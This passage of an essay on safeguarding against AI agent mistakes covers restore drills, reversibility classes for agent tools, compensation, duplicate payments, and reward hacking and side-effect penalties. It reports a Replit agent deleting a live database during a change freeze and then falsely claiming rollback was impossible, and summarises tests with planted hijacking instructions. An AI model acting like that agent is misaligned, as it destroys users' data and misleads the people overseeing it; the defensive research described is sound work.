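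Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the route the agent used had no delay. Railway has since added one there, and now delays the deletion of backups as well. This would have saved PocketOS, because Crane noticed within minutes. But 48 hours is a very short retention time. The agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so a company that closed for the weekend would have discovered the loss on Monday, after the 48 hours had run out on Sunday afternoon.

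A Swedish television programme lost its finished edit that October because a backup failed, but an AI probably didn't delete it. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said that the production company had let an AI agent onto its server, where it wiped the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and denied this. It found that a person had deleted the show by mistake and that a backup had then failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's finding is better evidence than an anonymous claim, so it would be wrong to count this among accidents caused by agents.

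The case still helps in deciding what to keep. The editors could cut the series again because the raw footage survived, but TV4 had to move the premiere from November to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites *Aftonbladet*'s figure of hundreds of days of lost work. Raw material can serve as a backup, though rebuilding from it is slow. It is often worth protecting first, since people can redo the editing but cannot film the same contest again.

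### Testing the restore

Nobody discovered that TV4's backup didn't work until somebody needed it. The best-known example of this problem is GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) describes how, on 31 January 2017, an engineer was trying to rebuild an out-of-date copy of the main database. He meant to clear the copy's data folder but deleted the live database instead, and noticed within a second or two.

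GitLab then discovered that several of its backup systems were unusable. Its engineers reported that the regular backups had been failing because the backup program and the database were different versions, and that a mail system had rejected the warnings. GitLab restored its data from a snapshot made six hours earlier for the staging environment. Even if the second copy of the database had been up to date, it could not have replaced a backup, because a live copy repeats every change, including deletions.

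The only good evidence that a backup works is a successful restore, and a few successes prove less than people tend to think. If each restore independently has the same unknown chance p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when p is above about 3/n, so n successful restores in a row are good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

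An owner who has held one drill a month for a year without a failure can therefore be confident only that fewer than about a quarter of restores will fail. In the earlier expected-loss example, backups that recovered 90% of the damage reduced the monthly loss from $10,000 to $2,800. If a quarter of restores fail completely, the loss is $4,600. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the owner would need about 300 drills without a failure, which would take almost six years at one a week. A script that restores the latest copy to a spare machine every night could run that many in ten months.

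The rule also works only if the drills resemble the real emergency. A nightly script that restores the newest copy does not test the six-week-old copy that the owner will need after a slow corruption. It also does not test whether anyone can reach the person who holds the offsite backup, and reaching that person took PocketOS far longer than the restore. Some drills should therefore simulate the machine deleting everything its credentials allow, and should time the whole recovery. Whoever runs them should check the restored records against known totals, since a database can open normally with half its rows missing.

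After a major change, such as a new version of the database, the owner should restart the count of clean drills. GitLab's backups failed because of this kind of version mismatch, and no number of clean drills on the old version would have revealed it.

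## Undoing actions: what can be reversed and how restoring fails

Even a backup that passes every restore test covers only what its owner controls, but an agent may also move money, send emails or change who can see a document. The owner therefore needs to know before each action whether anyone could reverse it, so that they can make a copy, ask a person to approve the action, or forbid it.

### Sorting actions before they run

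In planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it. For agents this is too generous, because it ignores who would have to take those actions and what other people do in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set stricter conditions. An exact restoration is possible only if:

1. someone recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action;
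2. whoever the agent acts for can already write that state back without anyone else's help;
3. nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Railway had a full copy of PocketOS's deleted database, for example, but Crane could not restore the database without Railway's help.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five Reversibility Classes. They have drafted labels for a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software.

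| Class | What undoing it takes | Example | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Reading rows from a database | 333 (62.1%) | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Recording changes in git | 31 (5.8%) | Act, then tell the owner |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to a state the owner accepts | Creating a database table | 18 (3.4%) | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
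| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | 39 (7.3%) | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Changing rows in a database | 115 (21.5%) | Never act without a person's approval |

An action takes the class of its worst effect, and any action the system does not recognise counts as R4. An owner can lower an action's class only by recording a reason, and can never lower it for an action that discloses information. For example, an owner might declare that a copy made beforehand turns an irreversible edit to a private file into a restorable one. The system must then confirm that the copy exists before each edit. If there is no copy, the edit returns to its original class.

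Treating unknown actions as irreversible is sensible because dangerous actions can look harmless. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it may call a function that changes data, and a filter that looks for dangerous words could miss such a command. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend lowering an action's class only when it matches a narrowly described form known to be harmless.

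More than a fifth of the tools in the registry are irreversible, but agents seem to use them rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, of which 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls from limited information about the systems around each agent. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. If the figure is roughly right, an agent that makes a thousand calls a day takes about eight irreversible actions, few enough for a person to check each one.

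The class labels are uncertain too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with the help of AI, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 (50.7%) got the same class as in the draft, 67 got a higher one and six got a lower one. The sample included every tool in the two smallest classes, where disagreement was common, and weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match to about 74%. But only one of the 31 R1 labels matched the review. R1 is the class that lets an agent change something first and tell its owner afterwards. Some of the disagreement was over what to count, such as whether other people might see the change before anyone reversed it. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the 50.7% as a measure of accuracy, because the only reviewer was one of the paper's two authors and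 worked from an AI's suggestions.

Many tools also come with hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes, 118 of the 481 tools they could compare got a different class from the one in the registry. No hint marks an action as compensable, so a refundable booking may be labeled the same way as a permanent deletion.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, the material the agent read contained planted instructions meant to hijack it. Their gate requests approval for any action from R2 upwards. Once the agent has read any data, the gate also treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the owner has listed the destination as safe. They could trace a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the gate would have paused all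 29. A simpler rule, which requests approval whenever the agent writes something, would have paused 18. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have interrupted the user 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

The gate catches eleven more attacks than the simpler rule, with nine more interruptions. That seems worthwhile, but all eleven depend on treating web visits as possible leaks, since an agent can leak data by visiting a web address that contains it. If web visits count as ordinary reading, the gate does no better than the simpler rule. The comparison also leaves out 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could not tie to one action. A replay cannot show what the agent would have tried after a refusal, or whether the user would have approved the attack anyway.

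Copying files before editing them prevented only one of 1,904 interruptions, because only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files met the conditions for a private copy, and just one of those 15 was in a harmless run. Owners whose agents mostly edit private files would presumably benefit more.

### Restoring without erasing later work

Suppose an agent spoils one paragraph of a shared report at ten o'clock, and a colleague corrects another at eleven. At noon the owner notices the damage and restores the copy from just before ten. This returns the whole report to exactly how it was then, so it also erases the colleague's correction.

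Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of restoring a file. The first writes back the whole saved copy. The second does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise leaves it for a person to sort out. The third, a *three-way merge*, compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. This separates the agent's changes from everyone else's, so the merge can reverse the agent's and keep the rest, unless the two overlap.

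| After the agent's edit | Whole copy | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

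The results were the same for all four versions of the test file. But the versions were short invented texts, and nobody edited them while a restore was running. In a busy office, a colleague could save a change just after the system had checked that the file was unchanged. A merge can also succeed but produce nonsense, for instance if the colleague's paragraph discusses a figure that appeared only in the agent's paragraph.

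Databases have the same problem. In a test with SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database's original contents exactly, but it also destroyed the new row. An automatic check that compared the database with the backup would have reported success. A check on a restore therefore has to confirm both that the agent's mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

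If the agent has changed an existing value, the owner can make the reversal conditional. Suppose the agent raised a price from $20 to $25. The instruction "set the price to $20 if it is still $25" undoes the change but does nothing if a colleague has since set the price to $30. This method worked in Waghmare and Sufi's tests and left later changes to other rows alone. The owner needs a record of the old price, because the database's rollback command only works on changes that are not yet permanent, and the agent's change was already permanent when the tool reported success.

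The registry labelled git commits R1 because the user can step back to the previous commit. This also failed to restore the earlier state correctly in two cases, even though the undo command ran normally. In the first, a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, so stepping back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file survived on disk. In the second, the agent had made its commit in the middle of merging two branches, and stepping back restored the files but lost git's record that a merge was in progress.

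Whether an action is reversible may depend on the browser. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs containing half-written text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and all three lost unsaved text from a rich-text editor. The setups differed in other ways, so the browsers themselves may not be the cause. Still, any single label for "close tab", whether reversible or irreversible, will be wrong for some users, so owners should test the undo on the system where they intend to use it.

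### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore the earlier state, the owner has to settle for a compensating action. Suppose a travel agency's agent reserves a hotel room, takes $600 from the customer's card and emails a confirmation, all for the wrong week. The agency can cancel the room and refund the $600, although the payment company may keep its fee. The agency can't unsend the email, but it can send a correction. If the customer has already bought a non-refundable flight for the wrong week, the agency may have to pay for that too.

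*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates such repairs. It pairs each tool with another that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight", and logs every call with the details a repair will need, such as the confirmation number. When a step fails, the system retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a language model to look for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for each logged step in reverse order.

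Reverse order is a good default because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The order also affects who loses money if the repair fails halfway. If the agency refunds the customer and then can't cancel the room, it pays for an empty room, but if it cancels the room first and then can't make the refund, the customer has paid $600 for nothing. The email is an exception, since the agency shouldn't tell the customer it has returned the money until it has.

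A compensating action can fail like any other. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes it as a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. An agent may have permission to take payments but not to refund them, so the owner should check that it can issue a refund before allowing the charge. Leaving the step that is hardest to reverse until last also helps. If the agent emails the customer only after someone has checked the dates, most mistakes can be fixed with a cancellation and a refund.

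On complex problems, Perera and colleagues found their system at least 1.5 to 8 times better, in both speed and the amount of text the model had to process, than methods that leave recovery to a language model. But if the system finds no compensating action for a tool, it dangerously assumes that the tool has no side effects. In the hotel example, it could skip the email and report a complete rollback while the customer still had the wrong dates. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification. Treating unknown actions as irreversible is safer, because the system then requests approval when the list has a gap, instead of falsely reporting success.

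### Repeating an action the agent has forgotten

The owner has to know whether an action happened before compensating for it. Suppose an agent instructs a bank to pay a supplier. The bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the agent receives only an error. If the agent tries again, the bank may pay the supplier twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents cope with such lost replies. It ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with the reply missing. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but on tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of all trials. The main study used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues report the same gap between competence and recovery in newer commercial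 ones.

The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique reference attached to each request. A server that receives the same reference again returns the earlier result without repeating the action. Where the servers supported these keys, the agents recovered every time and duplicated nothing. But only three of the twelve tasks used such servers, so adding keys to every request reduced the overall duplication rate from 53.3% to just 45.4%. If the server ignores the key, the agent should check whether the payment went through before retrying.

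A rollback can cause a double payment even when the bank's reply arrived safely. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent pays Bob $500 and then crashes during a later step. The software that runs the agent restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. This doesn't reverse the payment, but the restored agent has no record of it and pays Bob again. The agent also creates a new reference for the second payment, so the bank doesn't detect the duplicate and Bob ends up with $1,000.

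Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank that checked for repeated references. All ten restored agents paid twice, while none of the ten that ran without a restore did. Ordinary programs usually send the same request when they resume, and idempotency keys rely on this, but a language model may write a slightly different request each time. Rounding differences in the hardware can change its output even when it is set to choose the most likely next word.

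Part of the solution is to have ordinary software, not the agent, derive the reference from the invoice number. An agent that pays the same invoice again will then send the same reference, and the bank can refuse the payment. The note that Zhuang and colleagues pass to a restored agent could also mention the earlier payment, but only if the agent wrote it there before the rollback.

Zheng and colleagues propose a log of external effects that does not depend on the agent's memory. Software between the agent and its tools records each irreversible call and its result in this log, which must be stored outside whatever the rollback restores. After a restore, a small language model compares every new call with the log, checking important details such as the amount and recipient and ignoring others such as timestamps. If the call repeats an earlier one, the software returns the old result instead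 of paying again. If the call differs, for example by naming another recipient, the software blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The call can then go ahead only as part of an explicitly separate branch of the work.

A restored agent may also hold an approval that it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's records, and the agent deletes them. If someone then restores the agent to a moment just after the approval, it could use the same approval to delete another customer's records. The server can prevent this by keeping its own list of used approvals. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a server with such a list rejected every reused approval, while a server that checked only whether approvals were genuine accepted them.

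Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem and proposed the log but did not build it. The model that compares the calls could make mistakes, perhaps by treating this month's rent as a repeat of last month's. But many agent frameworks need some such record. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 and found reports of trouble with side effects in every one, mostly repeated actions. None guaranteed that an action would run exactly once. A later paper, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), defines how agents should behave when they resume, tests five frameworks against that definition, and supplies a working repair that records external effects.

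### The Replit rollback

An agent may tell its user that a rollback is impossible when it isn't. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to his post, which the AI Incident Database preserves.

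If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could restore with an existing feature. Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*) that the agent had made up its answer and that it now searches Replit's documentation first. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones automatically, which is the more useful change because it makes the deletion less likely.

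According to the documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback also removes any edits the user has made since the checkpoint, along with database changes and the conversation with the agent. This is the whole-copy method, which erased the colleague's work in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. It is therefore worth saving the damaged state before rolling back, so that the owner can recover work done since the checkpoint and find out what went wrong.

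A few days later, Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, destroyed a user's files and could not restore them. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how the agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then moved the files one at a time into the nonexistent folder, which deleted them. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in that folder.

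Vanlightly argues that recovery should not depend on the agent, because the mistaken belief that caused the damage will also lead the agent to repair it wrongly. The Gemini case strongly supports this. So does the Replit case, though there the agent was wrong about the backup rather than the files. An agent can still request a rollback. AgentRewind lets the agent choose the checkpoint, but separate software restores it, so a confused agent might choose the wrong checkpoint but cannot damage the saved copy.

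### Stopping while there is still a way back

The methods so far depend on someone listing the irreversible actions or preparing an undo. An early alternative was to let a machine learn for itself which actions it could reverse. When a robot learns by trial and error, someone normally has to put it and its surroundings back as they were after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two controllers together for simulated robots, one to do the task and one to return everything to the starting position.

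The return controller also acts as an automatic halt. Before the robot takes an action a in state s, this controller estimates a value Q(s, a) for how well it could get back afterwards. If it scores 1 for a successful return and 0 for a failure, Q is the probability of success. The robot may act only if

Q(s, a) > Q_min

where Q_min is a threshold set in advance. Otherwise the robot does not take the action, and the return controller takes over and brings it back. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an *early abort*. It halts the robot while it can still clean up after itself.

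In a simple grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets. A running robot that could fall off a cliff needed fewer than about a tenth as many manual resets. It also learned to run better because it spent less time stuck at the bottom. But too much caution can prevent learning. In the grid world, some versions with a high threshold never explored far enough to solve the task.

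The robot also has to get stuck before it can learn what to avoid because, as Eysenbach and colleagues admit, it cannot recognise a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. That is tolerable in a simulation, but a company could not let its agent delete live databases to learn that deletion is permanent. The method also treats all failures as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. A real robot would also have to work out from noisy sensors whether it had returned to the starting state. If it measured only its own position, it might register a successful return even if it had left a broken glass behind.

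*POLAR* applies a related test to agents that use tools. It searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed call, and blocks the call if reversal looks too unlikely. Because it works from a description of the tools, it does not need to learn from earlier mistakes. But it does not simulate the full state that the call would produce, so it may miss side effects that the description leaves out. Other researchers have tried penalising machines for side effects.

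Despite this early start, most agents still cannot roll back what they have done. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed work on agents that keep memories, permissions and commitments from one task to the next. Of the 435 works they classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any kind of rollback, the rarest capability they looked for. None of the works from before 2025 offered it, and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did. The survey does not cover the whole field.

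Even 27 is a generous count, because it includes systems that only correct a stored fact or compensate for a half-finished task, as well as the few that try to reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. *UndoBench* has begun to report such figures for lost replies. For most other failures, an owner who wants to know r, the share of a loss they can restore, will have to break a copy of their system and try to repair it.

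## Defining a pathological outcome in advance

An owner who knows which effects they can reverse still needs an abort condition. This condition is hard to write, even for outcomes that anyone would recognise on sight.

### The patched wish

People usually begin by forbidding whatever went wrong last time. But when the user of the Outcome Pump forbids an explosion, the mother falls from a window instead. Yudkowsky adds exclusions to the wish, like those in a contract. The mother must leave the building, but not through an explosion, the walls crumbling until the building has no boundaries, or a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire.

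Invented figures can show what a patch does. Suppose she can leave the building in only three ways. As before, the probability of each outcome with the pump running is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of avoiding a reset.

| Way out | Ordinary chance | Chance of avoiding a reset | Share under the first wish | Share once explosions are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
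| Explosion | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 81% | 0% |
| Fall from a window | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 16% | 83% |
| Rescue by a firefighter | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 17% |

The patch makes a rescue more than five times more likely, but most of the probability moves to the next bad outcome. If the user forbids falls too, only the rescue remains, but only because the example has just three ways out. A real fire has countless others, and the pump selects among all of them, while the user can forbid only those they think of.

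Yudkowsky argues that people do not store a rule against blowing up a burning building with their mother inside. They reject the explosion because they picture it and see that she would die. Someone who writes down only the events they reject would need an entry for every possible course of events, which is like programming a chess computer by listing a move for every position. People also overlook methods they would never use themselves. For example, when experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, although some early biologists had expected such selection to make animals restrain their breeding.

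The claim that no safe wish is smaller than a whole morality covers trade-offs as well as disasters. A complete wish would have to settle whether to pull the mother out with a crushed foot, and how much to sacrifice for her if she had only eighteen months to live. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description could cover all the user's judgements, but not that it would be short. An abort condition can leave most of these questions open, because it only has to separate results the user could accept from those they couldn't, not pick the best one.

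### A list of forbidden results

The simplest abort condition is a list of pathological outcomes. Software compares the state of the world with each entry and halts the machine if one matches. Checking the list takes little computation, and after a halt everybody can see which entry caused it.

A list of pathological outcomes works best when its entries name results rather than causes. The user of the pump forbade explosions, which are only one way to kill someone. "Reset if her heart stops" would cover the explosion, a fatal fall, smoke and many causes nobody had thought of. A company could likewise halt its agent whenever the customer table loses more than 1% of its rows in an hour. That rule would catch a mistaken delete command, a faulty script and a misused password.

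The list misses any bad outcome it leaves out. The mother might survive with terrible burns, and an agent might scramble every customer's address without deleting a row. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that a list of forbidden changes is especially fragile when a machine gains the ability to affect new things, because nobody wrote entries for them. An owner could instead list the permitted results and have the machine halt at anything else, much as Waghmare and Sufi treat any unknown action as irreversible. This is safer, but it confines the machine to results its owner foresaw, which gives up much of the benefit of letting it choose the means.

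Another patch is to cap the measure. Suppose the pump's score stops rising once the mother is clear of the building. All three ways out then have the same chance of avoiding a reset, and the explosion's share drops from 81% to about 1%. But the fall's share rises to 90%, because falling was the most likely way out to begin with. A cap is still worth having because it removes the reward for extreme outcomes, but it leaves the user with whichever ordinary outcome is easiest to bring about.

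### Fixing the measure instead

An owner might prefer to improve the proxy until nothing pathological scores well, and do without a list. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. They describe a machine's behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If J(π) is the average total score of a policy π, a proxy and a true measure are *hackable* when there are two policies for which

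J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π looks like an improvement and makes things worse.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable, because whenever one set of clean rooms scores higher than another, the owner is at least as happy with it.

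That is true only if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. If it can also choose at random each day, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning just the bedroom on half of all days scores 0.5 on the proxy, and cleaning just the kitchen every day scores 0, but the owner gets an average of half a clean room a day from the first policy and a whole one from the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It also assumes that the score at each step depends only on the current state and action. The set of permitted policies must contain an *open set*, which roughly means that the machine may adjust the probabilities of some policy slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, two measures are unhackable only if they rank all the permitted policies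 identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. A useful proxy is therefore safe to maximise only if it ranks the permitted policies exactly as the true measure does.

Restricting the machine to a finite menu of policies helps, but merely excluding policies that score badly doesn't, because those within any fixed margin of the best score still contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any finite menu there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true measure and still distinguishes some policies from others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by adding a condition that rules out a degenerate kind of menu. The result is hard to use in practice because the proof constructs the proxy from the true measure, which the owner couldn't write down.

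The theorem is a good argument for abort conditions. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people must prevent hacking by restricting the available policies, controlling the optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all, and an automatic halt is one way to restrict what a machine can do. But the theorem proves only that a harmful switch exists, not that the machine will find it or that most proxies end in disaster. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's proxy would count as hackable if the robot could somehow solve climate change by neglecting the dishes, although nobody would consider that a fault in the proxy.

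*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more loosely, as occurring only when the optimised machine does worse on the true measure than some base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that correcting a proxy with feedback can rule out hacking in this sense. The looser definition is also closer to what an abort condition needs, because it sets a minimum standard without constraining how outcomes above it are ranked.

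An owner who wants to halt the machine before the damage happens needs a prediction of each plan's result. Even with a perfect measure of outcomes, errors in the predictive model can put a worse plan ahead of a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. A finite set of policies does not guarantee a way to avoid them, as it does with proxies. However, the paper derives a limited planning horizon within which a relaxed guarantee against reversals holds, which favours checking a plan a few steps at a time over approving it all at the start.

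### Departure from the normal

An owner can record what the machine usually does and halt it when it does something else, instead of describing which outcomes are bad. This doesn't require an account of anyone's values, and it can catch outcomes that nobody imagined, as long as they look unusual.

Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect that they will. Named after the economist Charles Goodhart, it holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several versions. In *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation pushes the proxy to extreme values, where conditions may be very different from those in which it tracked the goal. The original relationship may have been only an approximation, with errors that grow outside the familiar range, or the relationship itself may change, as when the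 wind exceeds what a gauge was built for and the readings come out too low. Similarly, the mother's distance from the fire is a good guide to her safety when she walks away or someone carries her, but not when she travels 200 metres in three seconds.

A high score can come from real merit or from a gap between the proxy and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of pushing the proxy ever higher depends on how quickly large gaps become rare. It may be merely useless or actively harmful, and harm is more likely when the distribution of gaps has a long tail. They assumed that the goal and the gap were independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and found that the kind of effect stayed the same when very large values of both the goal and the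 gap were rare. An owner seldom knows the shape of the tail, but the result supports stopping to look when a score is far better than anything seen before.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested for such failures in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulations: road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, blood-glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They trained models of different sizes on the proxies and checked the results against the true measures. Five of the proxies led to worse true results. In four of those cases, the behaviour changed abruptly once the model was large enough.

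In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was average speed. Smaller models let cars join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger models stopped them on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the slip road were stuck.

Studying the smaller models would not have revealed this. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and the true measure were positively correlated, but hacking still occurred. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise describes extremal Goodhart as a sharp change that often comes with little or no warning. A model's record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how a more capable replacement will behave.

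Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously* and argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. This is a strong argument for stopping early, but it doesn't help an owner choose where to stop. The traffic planner can do better by occasionally timing some actual commutes. If an owner can measure the true goal even occasionally, the abort condition should use those measurements.

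Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could find the bad models without access to the true measure. They gave each detector a trusted model, whose behaviour people had found acceptable, and had it estimate how differently another model would act in the same situations. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad model as more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Across five tasks, three detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. In the outbreak simulation, one detector scored 45% and another 88% on the same models. Each task had only 10 to 23 models, so the individual scores are rough. Still, an owner would have had no obvious way to tell beforehand which detector to use.

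Even a perfect detector of unusual behaviour would sometimes halt a machine for doing well. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing that move. A rule that halted play at any move that unlikely would have prevented it, along with Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which Google rated equally improbable and which won him his only victory of the match.

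A pathological outcome can also look normal. Wiener's bottle factory did the same thing every day until its owner went bankrupt, and comparing each month with the previous one would not have stopped it. Defining a pathological outcome as a departure from the normal is therefore most useful for routine work, such as running a payroll, where an unexpectedly good result has little value and someone else is checking that the routine still makes sense.

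### Large or irreversible side effects

A machine can also do damage unrelated to its task, like a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. A third kind of abort condition looks for large changes that the task did not require. Arbital argues that a list of bad effects must contain a great deal about human values, whereas "have fewer side effects" might be a simpler idea that a machine could learn from a manageable number of examples.

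Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this into a formula. At each step, the machine receives its ordinary reward minus β·d, where d measures its side effects and β sets how much they matter. To calculate d, the method compares the current state s with a *baseline* state s′, which represents how things would otherwise be:

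d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the machine can get from s to x, where 0 means it can't and 1 means it certainly can. So d is the average loss of reachability, which is why Krakovna and colleagues call it *relative reachability*. An owner could use d as an abort condition by halting the machine before any action that would raise d above a limit.

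Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. The robot is on the left or the right, and the vase is whole or broken, which makes four states. Before the robot moves, it can reach all four. If it walks through the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it goes around, it can still reach all four, so d = 0. With β = 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is five points, which is more than the robot would gain from a slightly shorter route. The penalty doesn't have to prevent useful damage, since a robot that earned 50 points for making an omelette would still break the eggs.

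With two vases there are eight states, and breaking both leaves only two within reach, so d = 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can still get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for the first vase and nothing more for the second. Relative reachability is better, but it still penalizes later damage much less than earlier damage. Each broken vase halves the number of states within reach, so the tenth adds less than 0.001 to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. That would help, but somebody would then have to specify which states matter, which the method was meant to avoid.

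What counts as a large effect depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, and the burning building example shows how much they differ.

| Baseline | How it can go wrong | The mother's death in the fire |
|---|---|---|
| The state when the machine started | The machine stops changes that have nothing to do with it. In one test, it took a dish off a sushi bar's conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. | Counts as a side effect, since she was alive at the start |
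| The state if the machine had never acted | The machine undoes its own good work. In another test, it earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back to break. | Does not count, since she would have died anyway |
| The state if the machine had skipped only its latest action | The machine ignores any damage that pausing would also cause. On a winding road, a self-driving car that paused would crash, so spilling coffee inside it adds no penalty. | Counts only if she would have survived had the machine paused just then |

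With the second baseline, the pump could kill the mother without being penalised for her death. Some versions of the measure penalise all changes, not just losses, and would treat her survival as the side effect.

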